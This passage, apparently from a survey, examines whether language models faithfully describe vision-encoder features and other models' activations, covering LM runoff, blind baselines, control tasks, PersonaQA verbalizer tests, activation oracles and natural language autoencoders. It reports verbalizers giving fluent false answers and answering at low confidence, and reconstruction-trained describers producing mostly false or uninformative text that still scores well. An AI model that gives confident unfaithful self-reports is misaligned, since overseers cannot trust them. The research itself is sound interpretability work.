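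Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to describe two DINOv2 features, one for branches and one for water. Most of the 16 participants whose answers they analysed identified the right concept, but the participants' predicted activations matched the real ones less closely than the language model's did. For branches, the correlation was 0.51 for people and 0.66 for the model. For water, it was 0.63 for people and 0.88 for the model. Two features are too few to establish how well people do in general, and both have ordinary names.

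A low score is also hard to interpret, because the feature may have no clear meaning or its meaning may be missing from the captions. As Chiaburu and colleagues point out, turning image regions into captions loses visual information. If a feature responds to something that the captioning model never describes, the language model can't infer it, and the feature scores badly however consistent it is.

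### What captions leave out

Encoders have features that people rarely mention in captions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) analyses a DINO encoder and reports that some features respond to illumination or motion blur across the whole image, and that information about position takes up a two-dimensional part of the encoder's vector space. Features it calls "Elsewhere" detectors are important when the encoder's vectors are used to classify images. The name suggests that they respond away from the object.

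A translator trained on captions has little reason to pass such features on. In LiMBeR, each training step changes the translation of a feature's direction $d$ by

$$\Delta W\, d = -\eta \sum_j \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}\,(z_j^{\top} d),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $z_j$ is a vector from the encoder and $s_j$ is the soft-prompt vector made from it. The factor $z_j^{\top} d$ measures how much of the feature the vector contains. If captions are the same whether the feature is strong or weak, the errors for images with much of it don't differ systematically from the errors for images with little of it. The terms then tend to cancel, and training doesn't teach the translator to represent the feature in any particular way.

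If the feature is correlated with something that captions do mention, the translator learns the correlated word instead. For example, motion blur is common in photographs of races, so a translator could learn to turn the blur feature into a soft prompt that makes "race" more likely. GPT-J would then write about a race when someone switched on the feature in a blank image. That description would depend on the feature and would often be true of the images that activate the feature, but it would misrepresent what the encoder detects.

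The method may also fail to name a feature whose name is rare in captions. In an example from Dani and colleagues, CLIP identified an American Staffordshire Terrier in a photograph, choosing the breed from the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 44% confidence, but DeViL described the animal only as a "dog". They suspect that the breed is too rare in CC3M's captions.

A feature that has no name can still be describable. One feature in Ferrando and colleagues' SAE seems to represent depth, and steering produced a description of a blurred, out-of-focus background that creates a sense of depth. English has no single word for this, but the phrase is clear. Phrases can often describe textures and positions too. When Krojer and colleagues trained a translator on questions about position, words such as "upper" appeared among its readings. For features like these, the captions are a bigger obstacle than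 the vocabulary, so training on text that describes blur, lighting and position should help.

This won't work for patterns that people can't perceive. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that image classifiers use patterns that help to predict the class of new photographs but are invisible to people. Small changes to these patterns can make a classifier label a cat as a dog even though the picture looks the same to us. Nobody could mention such a pattern in a caption. If the pattern tends to occur in photographs of dogs, a translator could learn to turn it into "dog". That would faithfully report what the pattern indicates to the classifier, but people still wouldn't know what it consists of or how to recognise it.

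### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that researchers coin words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so using a familiar word for a machine's concept hides the difference. In 2017, for example, OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a neuron that tracked the tone of reviews. Their proposal would give the neuron a new label, to remind researchers that what it tracks may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

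A useful word also has to be at the right level of detail. Nobody will have reason to reuse a word that refers to one exact pattern of activations, and a word that covers too much conveys nothing. The best example of people learning such concepts comes from chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

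One objection to coining a word is that ordinary language is sufficient, because a long description can express what no single word does. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that people can't easily combine or reuse a paragraph. The depth feature supports the objection, since people can understand it from one phrase, and a coined word would mainly save effort. A coined word would matter more for a feature that takes a page to describe, or for one that people can learn only from examples.

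Their method adds a token $w$ to a frozen language model's vocabulary and trains only its vector $E_w$, using prompts that contain the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The vector is in effect a soft prompt of length one that users can place anywhere in a sentence. In one experiment, they trained a word on the answers that a Gemma model rated highest and lowest. When they then asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, the average rating was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was the opposite of "good" in this sense, the model refused, which indicated that it rates refusals poorly.

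All of these experiments used text, but the idea could extend to vision. A feature's activations show which images contain it, without captions. One could use them as the correct answers to "Is there any $w$ in this image?" and train the vector of a new word $w$ until a frozen language model answers correctly. People would learn the word from images that activate the feature strongly or not at all. The translator would still have to pass the feature on to the language model, so it would probably need training on the same questions.

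*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) pairs an image of an unfamiliar object with a made-up name, alters the image step by step, and examines what vision-language models call the result. Using the same procedure with a coined word for a feature would show whether the model and people stop using the word at the same point.

Sharing a word for a concept doesn't guarantee that people and a model understand it the same way. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge this, and add that a new concept has to be close enough to what people already know for them to grasp it. They also say that people will not be able to reason about adversarial examples, the altered images that fool classifiers. A word for a pattern people can't see could let them refer to it, and perhaps ask a system to ignore it, but they couldn't learn to recognise it by looking at pictures.

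A frozen language model can sometimes describe a vector that did not come from text, even though nobody trained it to. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to serve as new words for seven properties of answers, such as being short or flattering, and asked the frozen model what each word meant. To check a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in the model's answers, and the longer definitions produced 83%.

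The definitions did not always work well. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the definition had only 32% of the intended effect, compared with 103% for the word itself. Some synonyms worked but made no sense to people. For a word that stood for single-sentence answers, the model gave the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and it also worked on a different model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A description of a visual feature could likewise have the right effect on a model without helping people understand the feature.

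These words also stood for things the language model could already do. A text-only model can write a short answer, so training only has to find a vector that triggers that ability. The model has no such ability for a visual pattern that no text mentions, so a new vector may have nothing in the model to trigger.

### Could a describer answer "I cannot name this"?

When a language model can't describe a feature, the faithful answer would be to say so, but the systems covered here are not trained or prompted to do this. Every caption in CC3M names something, so a translator trained on them learns only to make descriptions more likely. Ferrando and colleagues' prompt states that the image highlights an element and tells the model to begin with "The highlighted element in the image is a". A refusal would be ungrammatical after these words, which may partly explain why the largest model described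 a bird. People were not rewarded for admitting ignorance either, since Chiaburu and colleagues excluded participants who had given answers such as "I don't know" for both features.

A simple remedy would be to also train the translator on random vectors, with "I cannot name this" as the correct answer, but the system could then refuse the wrong features. It would probably learn to detect vectors that don't resemble those of real images, rather than features that have no name. A position signal or an invisible pattern occurs in ordinary photographs, so its direction may look normal, while the isolated direction of a nameable feature such as stripes may look strange.

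Testing the descriptions would provide a better training signal. One could describe many features, check how well each description predicts the feature's activations, and train the system to decline when the best description fails. Ferrando and colleagues' filter does something similar after the descriptions are written, leaving about 2,700 features without an accepted description. A describer trained this way could learn to recognise such features before describing them.

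However, the language model can decline only if the soft prompt shows that there is something it can't name. If the translator has learned to discard a feature, switching that feature on in a blank image leaves the soft prompt almost unchanged, and the honest answer would be that the image is blank. The translator would therefore have to signal that a feature is present even when no words describe it. A separate classifier that reads the encoder's vectors directly could provide this signal instead.

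The answer would also be ambiguous. A describer might decline because the feature has no consistent meaning, because English has no words for it, or because the words for it never appeared in the translator's training captions. More training data would help only in the last case. To tell these cases apart, researchers could show people the images that activate the feature most and ask whether they see anything in common. If people do, the words are available and the translator needs better captions. If they don't, the encoder may still reliably detect something that people cannot see.

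## Where else can the words come from, and which controls show it?

A system that never declines to describe a feature will finish its sentence even if the representation supplies only part of the content. The rest is hallucinated, even if it happens to be true of the image. It can come from the language model's writing habits, from associations the translator learned from captions, or from facts the language model learned from text. Researchers can detect each source with a control experiment that removes or replaces the representation and checks whether the words stay the same.

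### Why extra detail has to be guesswork

The language model has no access to the image, so its text can depend on the image only through the representation. If $X$ is the image, $Z$ the representation and $Y$ the text, they form a chain $X \to Z \to Y$. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to every such chain:

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information of $A$ and $B$, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. However capable the language model is, its text can't contain more information about the image than the representation does. The same holds for any single detail, such as whether the image contains a sandcastle.

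Suppose an encoder registers only whether a picture shows a beach, and half of the pictures in a collection do, so the representation contains one bit of information about each picture. The language model may turn this into a paragraph about children, a sandcastle and a red bucket, but the paragraph contains at most one bit about the picture. If the picture does show a red bucket, the paragraph is right by luck, because the model would have been just as likely to mention one for any other beach.

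The limit can be high for a real encoder. The roughly 200,000 numbers that the larger version of BEIT computes for a picture may well be enough to tell whether it shows a sandcastle on a beach. A successful linear probe would confirm this, but a failed one would be inconclusive, since BEIT may encode the detail in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

Pictures from the translator's training set are poor test cases. The representation may be distinctive enough to identify such a picture, and the translator may have memorised its caption. The text can then be right about details that the encoder has no feature for.

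### LM runoff

Merullo and colleagues describe one way in which such guesses arise and call it "LM runoff". Once GPT-J has written "the beach", it may continue with "building a sandcastle" because these words go together in text. A reader would then think that GPT-J had received information about both. In terms of probabilities, with $s$ for the soft prompt,

$$p(\text{beach, sandcastle} \mid s) = p(\text{beach} \mid s)\; p(\text{sandcastle} \mid s, \text{beach}).$$

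In pure runoff, the second factor is the same for every beach picture, and only the word "beach" depends on the image. Mistakes spread the same way, so if GPT-J calls a desert a beach, it may then mention a sandcastle.

Suppose the representation carries only "beach", and 30% of the beach captions in the training data mention a sandcastle. The caption loss is lowest if the language model mentions a sandcastle with probability 0.3 for every beach. About 300 of 1,000 sentences sampled for one picture will then mention a sandcastle. "Sandcastle" will be among the most frequent nouns, so a filter that keeps frequent words, like the one in TExplain, won't remove it. Sampling more sentences only gives a more precise estimate of the 30%.

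A stricter filter removes some of these words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another language model's internal vectors. When the oracle had to find a secret word, 46.6% of its single answers were right. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers per case and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of the accepted words were right.

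Under this rule, "sandcastle" would pass in about one of every 600 attempts. But if 90% of beach captions mention the sea, "sea" would pass in 93% of attempts, even for pictures that don't show the sea. A real feature that captions mention only half the time would pass in 5% of attempts. Agreement between samples shows how likely the language model is to produce a word, but not whether the word comes from the representation.

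Comparing beaches with and without sandcastles can show where the word "sandcastle" comes from. Suppose we sample 1,000 sentences for each group. If the representation carries only "beach", about 300 sentences in each group will mention a sandcastle. The expected difference is zero, with a sampling error of about two percentage points. If the representation registers sandcastles and the translator passes this on, more sentences will mention them in the group with sandcastles.

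The sentences should come from many pictures, because the peculiarities of any single picture could affect the count. The groups should also match in other respects. For example, pictures of sandcastles probably show more children, so if the encoder detects children, the language model may mention sandcastles more often in the first group even though the encoder has no feature for sandcastles.

Merullo and colleagues consider the problem "very limited", since their results on several large datasets show that some image information gets through, even if its full extent is impossible to know. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that anything gets through, but a researcher who uses captions to study an encoder needs to know which words came from the image and can't learn that from an average score.

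### Removing the image

A blind baseline measures the language prior, which is what the language model tends to write regardless of the representation. To apply this baseline to runoff, one could give GPT-J the words "A picture of a beach" without a soft prompt and count how often it mentions a sandcastle. If it mentions one about as often as it did with the picture, its knowledge of ordinary text is enough to explain the word.

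A system can beat a blind baseline without transmitting any learned visual feature. When Merullo and colleagues asked GPT-J questions about pictures without giving worked examples, it answered 20.6% correctly with no visual input, 24.9% with BEIT and 25.3% with the random ResNet. The untrained ResNet helped as much as BEIT did, so a comparison with the blind baseline alone can't show that BEIT's learned features helped.

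This is probably because a trained translator also influences how GPT-J writes. It has learned to produce soft prompts that lead to short descriptions, which may make a short answer more likely whatever the picture shows. The random ResNet's advantage over the blind baseline shrinks from 4.7 points without examples to 1.0 with one example and 0.4 with four, as would be expected if worked examples also make short answers more likely. A fairer blind baseline therefore keeps the translator and removes only the picture, as Frozen's developers did when they trained on blacked-out images. Another option is to use the soft prompt of an unrelated picture.

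### What the translator learns by itself

LiMBeR's random-encoder controls scored about 5 on captioning, against 22.3 for BEIT, which shows that the linear map and GPT-J can't produce captions as good as BEIT's without a trained encoder.

But a random network still gives different vectors for different pictures, and a more powerful translator could learn to use these differences. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all of the input. The random-encoder score for LiMBeR's linear map is therefore weak evidence about a translator with 180 million weights, like SAVERA's, so each new translator needs its own control.

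Hewitt and Liang added a control that measures how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a network that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "horse" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, the probe can only learn them by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

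| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe does almost as well on the random task, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode grammar. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random parts of its input during training, didn't reliably help, but a much smaller hidden layer did.

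Two later papers question what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task by returning the tag each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probe reads a network with random weights. The score therefore depends on how well the representation distinguishes words as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

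The second objection matters more for images. Photographs of horses all differ, unlike occurrences of the word "horse", so a translator can apply an arbitrary name to new photographs of horses only if the encoder gives horses similar vectors. A high score on an image control task is therefore also evidence that the encoder separates the groups.

There are two ways to turn the idea into a control for captions. One is to shuffle the captions among the pictures before training. The captions then contain no information about their pictures, so the translator can reduce the loss on new pictures only by learning how captions are generally written. With this translator, the language model would write typical captions whatever the picture shows, and their score would measure how much a system gains from caption style alone.

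The other way is to swap names consistently, which is closer to Hewitt and Liang's design. Xu and colleagues did this by giving birds the names of school supplies. Their translator scored slightly higher with the swapped names, a selectivity of about −1.4 by Hewitt and Liang's definition, so it learned wrong names at least as easily as right ones.

This doesn't make the correct names unfaithful, because they still depend on the representation. Even a translator that learned to call birds "pencils" would need vectors that separate birds from other things. But the match between a feature and its word comes from the training captions. If the captions used "race" for images with motion blur, a translator with low selectivity would learn that word as readily as "blur". Neither a blind baseline nor a random encoder would reveal this mistake, because the word still depends on a learned feature.

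### Do verbalizers report what the other model has learned?

A verbalizer is a language model that puts the internal vectors of another model, the target, into words. Those words can also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge of the world, and a control for this has to use facts that only one of the two models has learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, with language models as both verbalizer and target. They use "privileged information" to mean information that one can get from the target's internal vectors but not from its input or by questioning the target.

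Two methods were tested, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes needs no training when the target and the verbalizer are the same model. It inserts the vector of the target's last input token into each layer of the verbalizer in turn, and a question counts as answered correctly if any of the resulting outputs contains the answer. LIT uses the vectors of all tokens and gives one answer, but the verbalizer must first be fine-tuned on questions about such vectors.

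The first experiment used questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. Li and colleagues also tested a text-only baseline, in which the language model received the target's input text and the question but no vectors. With Llama 3.1, this baseline answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral, it averaged 68%, compared with 61% and 27%. A verbalizer can therefore do well on this benchmark without reporting anything that the target added to its input. The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. Rerunning it in a different order on the graphics cards raised its average from 38% to 49%.

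Li and colleagues then tested whether the vectors contain enough of the input text for a verbalizer to rely on the text alone. They trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the vectors. This model reproduced the text almost word for word from the vectors of all tokens. From a single vector, it kept the structure but changed details. For example, a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. They then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model that had no access to the vectors. With the text rebuilt from all vectors, Llama scored 0.82 on currencies and 0.68 on products, while LIT scored 0.79 and 0.67. LIT did better on athletes' sports, scoring 0.84 to Llama's 0.76.

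*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same problem for activation oracles, which can answer by paraphrasing text recovered from the vectors. It adds that apparent successes can also come from the oracle's own ability as a language model.

In the next test, Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read vectors from Llama, a different model family. LIT's average over the six kinds of question fell from 0.64 to 0.08, and its score on currencies fell from 0.79 to zero. Patchscopes, limited here to one layer, scored about 0.1 with either verbalizer. Asked where paella comes from, based on a text about the Balearic Islands, the Llama verbalizer answered "the Balearic Islands" and Ministral answered "Japan". Both answers are fluent, and someone who saw only the second would have no sign of an error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have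 been inadequate and don't conclude that the transfer is impossible.

### People who don't exist

The verbalizer could have learned the answers to the benchmark questions from its own training data, so Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country, a food, a drink, a music genre, a sport and a board game. They fine-tuned the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. During the test, the target's input was only "My name is" and the person's name, so the verbalizer could get the other facts only from what the target had learned.

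The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the facts suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the same names have facts taken from other people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both the names and the facts are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

On the original version, LIT named the right country for 72% of the people, but the text-only baseline reached 36% by guessing from the names. On the shuffled version, LIT's accuracy fell to 3% on countries and didn't exceed 8% on any attribute. On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on every attribute. When questioned directly, the target got between 50% and 92% right, depending on the attribute, so it had learned these facts.

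The shuffled version also shows where the wrong answers came from. Li and colleagues found that 94% of LIT's answers about countries matched the original facts, which this target had never learned. The verbalizer recovered the name from the vectors and gave the country that the name suggests.

The scores for Patchscopes on the shuffled facts look better at first, with 24% on sports and 27% on board games. But its rule accepts a hit in any one of many outputs. Llama has 32 layers, and if each output had only a 1% chance of containing the right answer, independently of the others, at least one would be right in

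$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27\%$$

of cases. To check this, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama model the same questions as many times, without any vectors. It scored 19% on both attributes. They think that its longer answers, which they cut off after 20 tokens, account for the remaining gap.

The zero on the fantasy version is less conclusive than it seems, because the verbalizer had never seen the word "Zephyrball" and might not have been able to write it even with the right information. The shuffled version avoids this problem by using ordinary words.

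The other doubt is whether the facts were in the vectors. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when asked, so the vectors for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" need not contain his favourite sport. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about their own version of PersonaQA. Their fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people, but were close to chance when asked the same things as yes-or-no questions.

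Karvonen and colleagues got a more positive result. They used 100 people with shuffled facts and trained their oracles on a wider range of tasks, using only vectors from models that had never learned about these people. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. Neither the names nor the oracles' own knowledge could supply these facts, so some of them must have come from the vectors. This refutes the strongest reading of Li and colleagues' results, that verbalizers can only report their own knowledge. But even the best oracle was wrong about two-thirds of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues add that oracles often answer when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

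### How much of the reverse test is guessing?

Li and colleagues also reversed the test. They trained the verbalizer on facts about invented people, then used it to read vectors from an ordinary Llama model that had learned nothing about those people. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero. The table compares this with an experiment in which both models had learned from the fantasy data and the questions were about people who were not in the verbalizer's training data.

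| Attribute | LIT, target had learned the facts | LIT, target had not | Patchscopes, target had learned the facts | Patchscopes, target had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
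| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The scores in the reverse test range from 0.12 to 0.50 and should be compared with the score from guessing, not with zero. For these experiments, Li and colleagues limited each attribute to ten answers so that they could also train probes. A verbalizer that has learned the ten invented countries and names one at random will be right at least 10% of the time. If some answers are more common than others, it can do better by always choosing the most common one.

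LIT gives one answer, so random guessing among ten equally common options would score 0.10, a bit more than a third of its 0.27 average. Guessing explains nearly all of its score on countries but not its 0.45 on foods. The rest could come from some answers being more common than others, or from memory. According to Li and colleagues, the verbalizer had already learned about the people named in this test, so it may have recovered a name from the vectors and used what it had learned about that person.

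Guessing could fully explain Patchscopes' scores. If each of the 32 outputs contained one of the ten options, picked independently and at random, at least one output would be right in 97% of cases ($1 - 0.9^{32}$). The actual scores are far lower, presumably because many outputs repeat each other or contain none of the options.

Whether or not the verbalizer was guessing, its correct answers didn't come from the target, which had never learned them. A verbalizer can therefore give correct answers that aren't in the vectors. The scores also weaken the evidence from the experiment in which the target had learned the facts. LIT averaged 0.24 there, and the verbalizer did just as well with a target that hadn't learned them. The two tests apparently used different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that the target contributed nothing.

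A linear probe trained on the target's vectors averaged 0.25 on people absent from the verbalizer's training data, about the same as LIT. Li and colleagues think the probe's successes are more likely to come from the vectors, since a probe has no knowledge of the world. But a probe can also learn which answers are common, and this one was trained on only 160 people and tested on 40. The missing control is a blind baseline in which the fantasy-trained verbalizer gets the same questions without vectors or with the vectors for a different name. That score would replace the assumed 10%.

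### The wording of the question

The words can also come from the request to the verbalizer. When Li and colleagues paraphrased their questions, LIT's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on average, but by as much as 60% for some questions about food. They also added false suggestions. For a text about a New Zealand coin, they asked about the official currency and said that it must be the shekel, and LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

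Systems that describe visual features face the same risk. A prompt to name the highlighted object presupposes that there is an object, so the language model may describe a texture or a lighting effect as one. Repeating the request in several wordings, including some with false presuppositions, would show which parts of a description depend on the prompt.

### What carries over to vision

Li and colleagues tested vectors that came from text, so not all of their results apply to an encoder such as BEIT. Their general finding was that a language model can combine a small amount of information from another model's vectors with its own knowledge and produce a correct result, and this does apply to such encoders. A name was enough to suggest a country in PersonaQA, just as "beach" is enough to suggest a sandcastle in a caption.

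Li and colleagues wanted to know what the target adds to its input, so they learn nothing new from a verbalizer that only reconstructs the input. They note that the older benchmarks can show only whether the target has removed information. But that is a large part of what researchers want to know about a vision encoder. If an encoder gives squirrels and rabbits the same vector, it has removed the difference between them, and a faithful description of what remains is informative even though all of it was already in the picture.

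The text-only baseline gives the language model the complete input and withholds only the vectors, whereas a blind baseline in vision withholds the picture as well. The equivalent for images would be to give the model a person's detailed description of the picture. If the model answers questions equally well from this description, the questions can't show what the encoder adds, but they can still show what it loses.

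The failure between Llama and Ministral doesn't directly apply to vision either. A vision encoder and a language model are always different models, and LiMBeR shows that a translator trained on millions of captions can connect them to some extent. But the translator then becomes another source of words, a source that is absent when Patchscopes uses a model to read its own vectors. A vision experiment therefore needs the controls for both the translator and the verbalizer's knowledge.

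Vision makes it easier to find the source of facts that pictures can't show. A language-free encoder can't have learned from pictures that a particular motorcycle is the world's most popular, unless the pictures contained this as printed text. If a description includes such a fact, the language model or the captions must have supplied it. Visual details are harder to trace, since a language model can write "yellow" for a banana whether or not the encoder registers colour.

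The reverse test suggests a way to measure this. One could give the encoder grey versions of colour photographs and ask the language model for the objects' colours. The vectors can then contain no more about colour than the shapes and brightness suggest, so the share of correct answers would show how often a guess succeeds. Only a higher score on the original photographs would count as evidence that the encoder supplies colour information. Objects whose colour varies, such as cars, would make the better test, because text gives the language model little basis for guessing their colour.

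## How can one test that a description says what the feature contains?

A word can depend on the representation and still be wrong, as when a translator turns motion blur into "race". Blind baselines and random encoders don't reveal this kind of mistake. To find it, one has to compare the word's meaning with what the feature responds to.

One can test a description in four ways, though a wrong description can pass any one of them. One can use the description to predict which images activate the feature, rebuild the feature's vector from the description, edit the vector and see which words in the description change, or check each claim against a linear probe.

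### Predicting which images activate the feature

A good description of a feature should let someone predict its activations without having seen them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used this idea to score explanations of neurons in GPT-2, an early text-only model. First, a language model receives pieces of text with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Then, in a step called simulation, a language model receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activations. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

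OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Their scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised each explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better explanations. Chiaburu and colleagues later scored DINOv2's features in much the same way.

A high score rules out an unrelated description, but not a description of something that usually accompanies the feature. If most of the blurred photographs in a collection show races, for example, "race" will predict the activations of a blur feature quite well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this problem themselves, and that such a description may fail on different data.

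In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to the GPT-2 explanations. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

A high correlation can hide such errors. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 pictures, a description fits 100 pictures, and 70 pictures are in both groups. The correlation is 0.70, far above the best average for DINOv2's features (0.43). Yet the description misses 30 of the 100 pictures that activate the feature and fits 30 that don't.

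For vision models, it can be hard to find enough photographs that match an arbitrary description. Kopf and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, solved this with an image generator. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a method for describing neurons in vision models, sets out their procedure in three steps. One generates pictures from the description, records the neuron's activations on them and on random natural photographs, and compares the two sets. One of the two scores is the area under the ROC curve,

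$$\text{AUC} = P(a_{\text{gen}} > a_{\text{rand}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a_{\text{gen}} = a_{\text{rand}}),$$

where $a_{\text{gen}}$ is the activation on a randomly chosen generated picture and $a_{\text{rand}}$ the activation on a random photograph. A description unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every generated picture activates the neuron more than every photograph does. Ferrando and colleagues used this kind of score for the descriptions they obtained by steering.

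This test covers only half of the condition that Huang and colleagues set. It checks whether pictures that fit the description activate the neuron, but not whether other pictures activate it too. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the description "dalmatian" can score close to 1. The description "animal" scores only about $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ if a fifth of the generated animals are dogs and the others activate the neuron no more than random photographs do. Hallucinated detail also may not lower the score, since "a dalmatian beside a red bucket" still produces pictures of dogs. To test the other half, one can collect the photographs that activate the neuron most and count how many fit the description.

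The generator can also add properties that often accompany the one described. A prompt for a race may produce blurred cars because many of the photographs in the generator's training data were blurred. *LINE* also uses generated pictures to find its descriptions, so the same bias could affect both a description and its score. Testing with real photographs in which blur and races occur independently would avoid this.

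### Rebuilding the vector from the text

Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to recover the vector it describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together for this purpose. The first, a verbalizer $V$, writes a text $t$ about a vector $h$. The second, a reconstructor $R$, receives only the text and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average squared error,

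$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2, \qquad t \sim V(h),$$

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The vectors came from inside Claude models. The verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of the model under study, but neither stayed frozen. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote several texts for each vector, and training made the texts with smaller reconstruction error more likely. Nobody had to label what the vectors contained. The systems typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance after initial training on summaries written by Claude, and 60% to 80% by the end of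 training.

Training for reconstruction discourages text that is the same for every vector. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which every text used for the initial training ended with a call to destroy Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because the sentence took up limited space without helping the reconstructor.

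It does much less against false statements. In another experiment from the same study, the initial texts were false by design, although they usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. The trained system explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a system trained on ordinary summaries, yet a Claude model judged 99.3% of the first system's claims to be untrue of the input. Even in the system trained on ordinary summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. One likely reason that false descriptions can score so well is that the last word supplies most of what the reconstructor needs. A system whose initial texts described only the end of the input explained 67% of the variance.

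Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify a vector without describing it, much as a catalogue number identifies a painting. The error measure also gives little weight to small features. If stripes account for 1% of the variance in a set of vectors, leaving them out of the text raises the error by only about one percentage point.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested each claim in a description by replacing it with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The descriptions came from a publicly released verbalizer for a Qwen model. Their reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a measurable difference. The 2% is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control where the vectors were known to contain a topic, it recovered that topic only 28% of the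 time. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the general topic, and that the specific facts are largely missing from the vectors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar check by deleting claims. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

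Better reconstruction also doesn't always produce more useful text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several abilities of such systems during training. For about the first 100 steps, the texts became more informative about how the model had solved a mathematics problem and about the period in which an author had written. They then became less informative about both, even though reconstruction kept improving.

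### How two networks can agree on a private code

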